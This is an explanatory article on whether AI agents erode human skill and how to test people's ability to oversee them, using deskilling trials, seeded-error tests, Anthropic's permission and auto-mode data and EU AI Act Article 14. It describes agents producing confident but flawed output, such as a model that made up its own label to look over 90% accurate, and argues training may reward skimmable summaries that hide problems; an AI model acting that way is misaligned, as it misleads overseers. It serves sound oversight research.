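A later trial used an agent that edits files directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web game. Half worked with the agent and half with a chatbot that gave only short, generic code snippets. The agent's users produced a more accurate game in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

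All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent started from better code but did not do much better, and they did worse once the analysis accounted for the quality of the first version. The withdrawal was only partial, since Balepur and colleagues let everyone use the chatbot, partly because a complete ban is hard to enforce. The task also tested whether the students understood one program, not whether they had become better or worse programmers.

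AI help doesn't always leave people worse off. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found no harm once the AI was removed, and a modest benefit for less educated participants. However, the follow-up questions were about the problem participants had just worked on with AI, so they may have remembered the AI's answers.

### Have experienced doctors lost skill?

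The evidence most often cited for lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

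The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the centres' intake had also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also lower than before AI was introduced. AI may not have made up for the doctors' lost skill, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

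The AI was also still in use on other days, so the doctors may have been less attentive on days without it and still have had the skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to a withdrawal test. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

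| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed reliably from its rate before AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. But no group worked without AI throughout, and the less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice by the last phase, which could have masked a loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland, is within the margin of error.

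*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study. The evidence that AI can hold back people learning something new is much stronger, because it comes from randomised trials. No study has yet shown that experts in general suffer a lasting loss of skill.

### Is the skill worth keeping?

If the agent is always available, an insurer might see no reason to pay for skills its analysts never use. A student in Balepur and colleagues' trial asked, "What's the point of learning all this", when AI can do the building. The researchers accept that finishing quickly may be enough for a personal project. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact code syntax to matter less, and left it out of their quiz.

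Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, respond to two further objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent, often working faster than a person can follow, takes actions that the person has to authorise. The second is that better-behaved agents may need less supervision. They consider it unrealistic to expect agents that never fail.

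People may need the underlying skill to recognise an agent's mistakes, to keep working during an outage, or to do confidential work that they cannot give to the agent. If the claims agent is down for a day, most claims can wait, but a family whose house has just burned down needs a hotel that night. The insurer can therefore decide, for each subtask, which skills its analysts should keep. They can probably forget how to copy dates quickly, but someone has to be able to find the right policy clause. Keeping a few analysts in practice may be enough for an outage, but if every analyst has to check the agent's choice of clause, they all need to be able to find the right one themselves.

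### Learning when to use the agent

People can also learn from working with an agent if they find out which answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. Only 10 of them told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

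The table gives average synergy as Hedges' g, with 95% intervals:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Feedback may let people discover which explanations to believe. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

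The positive result for feedback with explanations rests on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways. Participants may also have learned when to trust the AI without getting better at the task, and only testing them without the AI could show whether they had improved. The insurer could address both problems by training analysts on closed claims, showing a random half of the analysts the right decision after each claim, and then testing everyone without the AI.

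### Designs that protect learning

The evidence is best for the maths tutor that gives hints, because Bastani and colleagues assigned it at random. A claims agent could work similarly by pointing a new analyst to the relevant page of the policy and leaving the decision to her.

*AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a system built to teach programming with an ordinary language model and a language model set up as a teacher, in a trial with 54 people. Users of the purpose-built system gained the most on a test with new problems a week later. All three groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether any of them learned more than they would have without it.

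Other studies suggest that people learn more if they keep thinking while help is available. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, people who worked alone for longer before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better at a game with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Those who often explained their reasoning to the AI did better alone than people who had never had AI help. People in both studies chose how to behave, so an evaluator still has to test whether an agent that makes users try first, or explain their thinking, has the same effect.

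Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI, or rotate between doing the work with and without it. They don't test this, but an insurer could do so by having a randomly chosen half of its analysts work without the agent one day every two weeks. Results from those days alone would have the same weakness as the Polish study, since analysts may pay less attention when they know the agent will be back tomorrow. After six months, the insurer should therefore take the agent away from both halves for a week or more and compare their performance.

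## Testing whether people can oversee the agent

Doing a job and supervising an agent that does it take different abilities, so an evaluator has to test them separately. An analyst who handles claims well without the agent may still approve the agent's mistakes. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes oversight as the work of supervising agents so that people can recognise and deal with the agents' failures.

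Suppose the claims agent is about to pay $40,000 for a fire under a policy that lapsed a week earlier. To stop the payment, the analyst must notice the policy date and understand what it means, since a late renewal might still cover the customer. She also needs a control that works, the authority to use it and enough time before the money is sent. She must also be willing to intervene, which is less likely if her manager counts closed claims per hour. If any of these is missing, the payment goes through.

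### Out of the loop

A person is "out of the loop" when automation has been doing the work and they can't readily take over. Endsley and Kiris studied this in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995) by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening and what it meant, took longer to make decisions.

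People's awareness depended heavily on how much control they kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing. Those who watched the system didn't have to work anything out for themselves.

People can lose track of what an agent has done even if they have lost no skill. An insurance analyst may know how to settle a fire claim but not know what the agent has already promised the customer. To measure this problem, an evaluator can stop the agent halfway through a claim and time how long the analyst takes to make a correct next decision. The evaluator can then compare that time with the time taken by analysts who handled the same claim by hand up to that point.

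### Why people miss rare errors

A reviewer who has just approved 99 sound claims has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, so she looks less closely and wants stronger evidence before she objects. She has also had few chances to learn what the agent's errors look like. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Anthropic tested something similar with its coding agent Claude Code, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one request in which a clearly dangerous command had replaced the real one. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than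 most users. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the people who clicked fastest, which would explain part of the drop.

A recent failure can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. When a task with a hidden defect came right after one the agent had visibly failed, people fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

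### A seeded-error test, step by step

A seeded-error test places known mistakes in the agent's work, because an evaluator has to know where the errors are to measure how many of them reviewers miss.

1. **Choose realistic errors.** The best source is the agent's own record of mistakes. In Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of professional work in healthcare and finance, agents accepted premises that the documents contradicted and carried wrong inputs through otherwise consistent analyses. A claims test could include a wrong date of loss that every later paragraph repeats. It should also include omissions, since the scientists whom Ai2 interviewed worried about evidence that an agent leaves out.
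2. **Check the other items.** Experienced examiners have to confirm that the supposedly sound items are sound. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds one of the agent's real mistakes gets a false alarm for it.
3. **Decide how often errors appear.** With one error in ten items, 200 items contain 20 errors, but errors that common keep reviewers alert. With one in a hundred, the insurer needs 2,000 items for the same 20 errors. It can use the higher rate to compare two agents quickly and the lower one, over several weeks, to estimate how many errors analysts catch in ordinary work.
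4. **Tell reviewers about the test.** They should know that planted errors will appear over the next few months and how the insurer will use the results, but not when or in which files. This warning may make them more careful, so the results will probably be better than their normal performance.
5. **Prevent harm.** The insurer should use closed claims, or have the software hold back any payment or letter that contains a planted error until someone has removed it.
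6. **Record four things.** A hit is a planted error that the reviewer flags for the right reason, and a false alarm is a sound item that they flag. The time to intervene runs from when the error becomes visible to when the reviewer stops the agent. For the quality of the repair, an examiner checks whether the final result is right and whether the correction has caused a new problem.

The time a person needs to intervene matters only relative to the time available. If someone needs ten minutes to stop a payment, that is fast enough when the payment goes out at the end of the day, but too late when it goes out after five minutes.

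### Detecting errors and being ready to object

Here are invented results for the insurer's two agents, with 20 planted errors among 200 items for each:

| | Agent A's reviewers | Agent B's reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 4 of 20 (20%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Sound items wrongly flagged | 4 of 180 (2.2%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.17 | 1.53 |
| Response criterion, c | 1.43 | 0.51 |

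B's reviewers catch three times as many errors, but they also raise more than four times as many false alarms. Someone who flagged everything would catch all 20 without being able to tell good work from bad. Signal detection theory therefore separates the ability to tell errors from sound work (sensitivity) from the amount of evidence a person wants before objecting (the response criterion):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

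c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For A's reviewers, z(0.20) is −0.84 and z(0.022) is −2.01, which gives a d′ of −0.84 + 2.01 = 1.17. A d′ of zero means a reviewer can't distinguish errors from sound items. A reviewer with a higher c is more inclined to accept the agent's work. If reviewers catch every error or none, z is infinite, so evaluators usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

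The two teams differ mainly in how readily their reviewers accept items. If A's reviewers kept their sensitivity but objected as readily as B's do, they would catch about 11 errors instead of four, but would wrongly flag about 25 sound items. With only 20 errors per team, the difference in d′ (0.37, with a standard error of about 0.49) could easily be due to chance. The difference in c (0.91, with a standard error of about 0.25) is much harder to attribute to chance, provided the items are independent.

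The insurer can use this distinction to decide what to fix. Reviewers with low sensitivity may need better access to the documents, or training in the agent's typical mistakes. Reviewers who can spot errors but seldom object may need more time, or a manager who doesn't penalise them for slowing things down.

How readily reviewers should object depends on how common errors are and on what missed errors and needless flags cost. Suppose a missed error costs $2,000 and a needless flag costs $100 in working time. In the test, mistakes by A's reviewers would then cost the insurer $32,400, and those by B's reviewers $17,800. If only two of 200 items contained an error, and reviewers missed errors and raised needless flags at the same rates as before, the expected costs would be about $3,640 for A and $3,580 for B. Only about 6% of the flags from B's reviewers would be right, compared with 40% in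 the test. Reviewers who are nearly always wrong when they object may soon stop objecting.

### Where reviewers lose track of the error

Because a hit rate doesn't show why reviewers miss problems, Dissanayake and colleagues tracked what people did after the agent handed over its code. Each person worked on six Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks in two, and visibly failed the checks in two. The instructions explained that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

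People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they didn't, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The number of cases shrank at each stage of the review:

| What the person did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Received code with a hidden defect | 71 |
| Did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
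| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop was at the stage where people had checked something, but nothing relevant to the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of a defect but did not realise what it meant.

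In a claims test, the insurer could record whether the reviewer opened the policy, compared its dates with the date of loss, flagged the mismatch and corrected the decision. Time spent on a file is a weaker sign of careful checking, because making a repair also takes time. People took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 when they didn't.

Four of the six tasks in this experiment contained a defect. Defects are probably rarer at work, so people may catch a smaller share of them there. Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

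#### Finished work that nobody understood

In their October 2026 think-aloud study, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to work with an agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left. Left to itself, the agent tended to make up the missing label from the same columns it then used to predict it, so the model's apparent accuracy of more than 90% was meaningless.

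Fifteen people submitted work with a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 people noticed, although the study counted four of them as experts. Two participants had asked their agents to check or criticise the work. Both submitted everything the task required but missed the flaw.

Ma, Iqbal and colleagues rated how involved each person stayed in the work. People who were more involved tended to complete less of the work (a correlation of −0.59) but understand it better (0.73). The seven people who understood their work best completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whose understanding could be scored.

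The evidence that heavy delegation led to more invalid work is weaker. Work from sessions that ended mainly in a finished product earned 52% of the available validity points, compared with 62% for work from sessions that ended mainly in understanding. With only 17 pieces of work scored, the gap could be due to chance. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

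Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. About 70% noticed that it had left out people who didn't use the software under study, but nobody noticed that the text interpreted a correlation of −0.005, practically zero, as a negative relationship. Hardly anyone found the flaws that required comparing a statement with the evidence. Evaluators should plant errors of this kind and report separately how often reviewers catch them, because a reviewer can read every line and still miss them.

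### How often users approve and interrupt

Companies that sell agents can observe far more people than a trial can recruit. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Neither figure shows how carefully users review what the agent asks or proposes, because careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, and a person may reject a sensible plan as a matter of taste. The evidence that users want fewer requests is clearer. About 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

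The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic data on how users' oversight changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

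*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) argues that delegating a lot and recovering from errors in time may be more effective than delegating little and inspecting nothing. But people interrupt an agent not only to correct it, but also because it is slow or because they have changed their minds. An interruption rate therefore can't show whether people step in at the right moments unless evaluators know where the errors are.

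Anthropic's answer is "auto mode", in which a second AI system reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test (89%). The human testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their decisions would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison counts the dangerous commands each reviewer stopped but not the safe ones it stopped by mistake, so it can't show which reviewer was better at telling the two apart. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. A filter for destructive commands also wouldn't detect a lapsed insurance policy.

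### Do agents make their overseers worse?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. They say agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and send so many approval requests that people stop paying attention. They add that people who no longer do the work themselves lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

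They add that training could make this worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make problems harder to notice, so users approve even more.

The evidence is strongest for the decline in attention, which fits the drop in refusals during Anthropic's longer sessions. It is less certain that experts lose skill, as the withdrawal studies showed. The training loop is a plausible mechanism, but Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

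They recommend combining several remedies. The table applies them to the claims agent.

| Remedy | What the insurer could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction before a decision | Have analysts record their own view before they see the agent's | Experiments with simpler AI advice found less over-reliance, but users may dislike it |
| Fewer, better-chosen approvals | Let the agent do routine steps and present the whole claim for review | Indirect: testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests |
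| Monitoring of reviewers | Plant errors and track review times | Planted errors reveal missed ones; a visible failure may improve attention only briefly |
| Training and practice | Teach typical errors and have analysts decide some claims unaided | Practice builds skill, but its effect on supervising agents is largely untested |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation | Limit how long anyone reviews without a change of task | Mostly research on older automation |
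| Better-designed roles | Don't let reviewers gain from approving more claims | An argument about incentives, not the result of a trial |

Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff. They suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. If an insurer cut analysts' bonuses for missed errors instead, the analysts would probably learn to flag everything.

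Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and activity records will solve the problem, as some developers might argue, but they point out that explanations take attention to read and can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) proposes a useful standard, that a record of an agent's steps should let people find errors accurately without needless effort.

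An insurer can test any of these remedies by giving it to a random half of its reviewers and planting the same errors for everyone. It should compare d′ as well as hits, because a notice that "AI can make mistakes" might make reviewers object more often without making them better at telling errors from correct output.

### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. These requirements apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

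The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by Annex I. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish technical standards. An agent that handles home insurance claims would probably fall outside these rules, because the only insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover.

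Article 14 of the AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch. It asks for awareness of automation bias, but a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still approve too much. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. A provider can build a good warning into the software, but it doesn't decide how many files a reviewer must clear each day.

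*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests don't easily cover such a requirement. Inspectors can verify that a stop button works, but they need a test with people to find out whether anyone presses it in time. A seeded-error test under the user's normal workload would be relevant evidence, although the Act does not prescribe one.

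### One person in both roles or a separate reviewer

Working closely with an agent helps a person supervise it because they know how the work developed. For example, an analyst who has spoken to the customer may see at once that the agent has the wrong date. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation, in which people and machines share control, as a way to keep people involved and aware. In the think-aloud study, the people who stayed most involved also understood their work best.

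But the same closeness can make her less independent. The analysts in Anthropic's farming trial mostly adopted the choices their agent favoured. A partner who helped choose a method is also poorly placed to question it, and may want to finish the claim.

A separate reviewer has no part in those choices and no reason to defend them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend an overseer who does not benefit when the work is approved. But a separate reviewer starts without the background, much like Endsley and Kiris's participants when their expert system failed, and needs time to catch up. The insurer also has to pay a second person.

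Suppose the analyst and the reviewer each catch 12 of the 20 planted errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they will catch about 17. If both rely on the same persuasive memo from the agent and miss the same eight, they will still catch only 12. Two people may also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of the 180 sound items, and these mistakes are also unrelated, together they will wrongly flag about 34, compared with 18 for one person.

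For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses that they must do this separately, so the second person can't simply countersign the first one's decision. An insurer could apply the same principle by giving the reviewer only the documents at first, then showing them the agent's reasons and the analyst's decision after they have recorded a decision of their own.

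For most claims, a second full review would cost more than it saves. It makes more sense when a decision is expensive or hard to reverse, such as refusing to pay for a destroyed house. The insurer can test whether a second review helps by planting errors in a set of files, then giving the same files to analysts who worked on them with the agent and to reviewers who did not. If the reviewers mainly catch errors that the analysts also catch, the insurer would do better to give the analysts more time.
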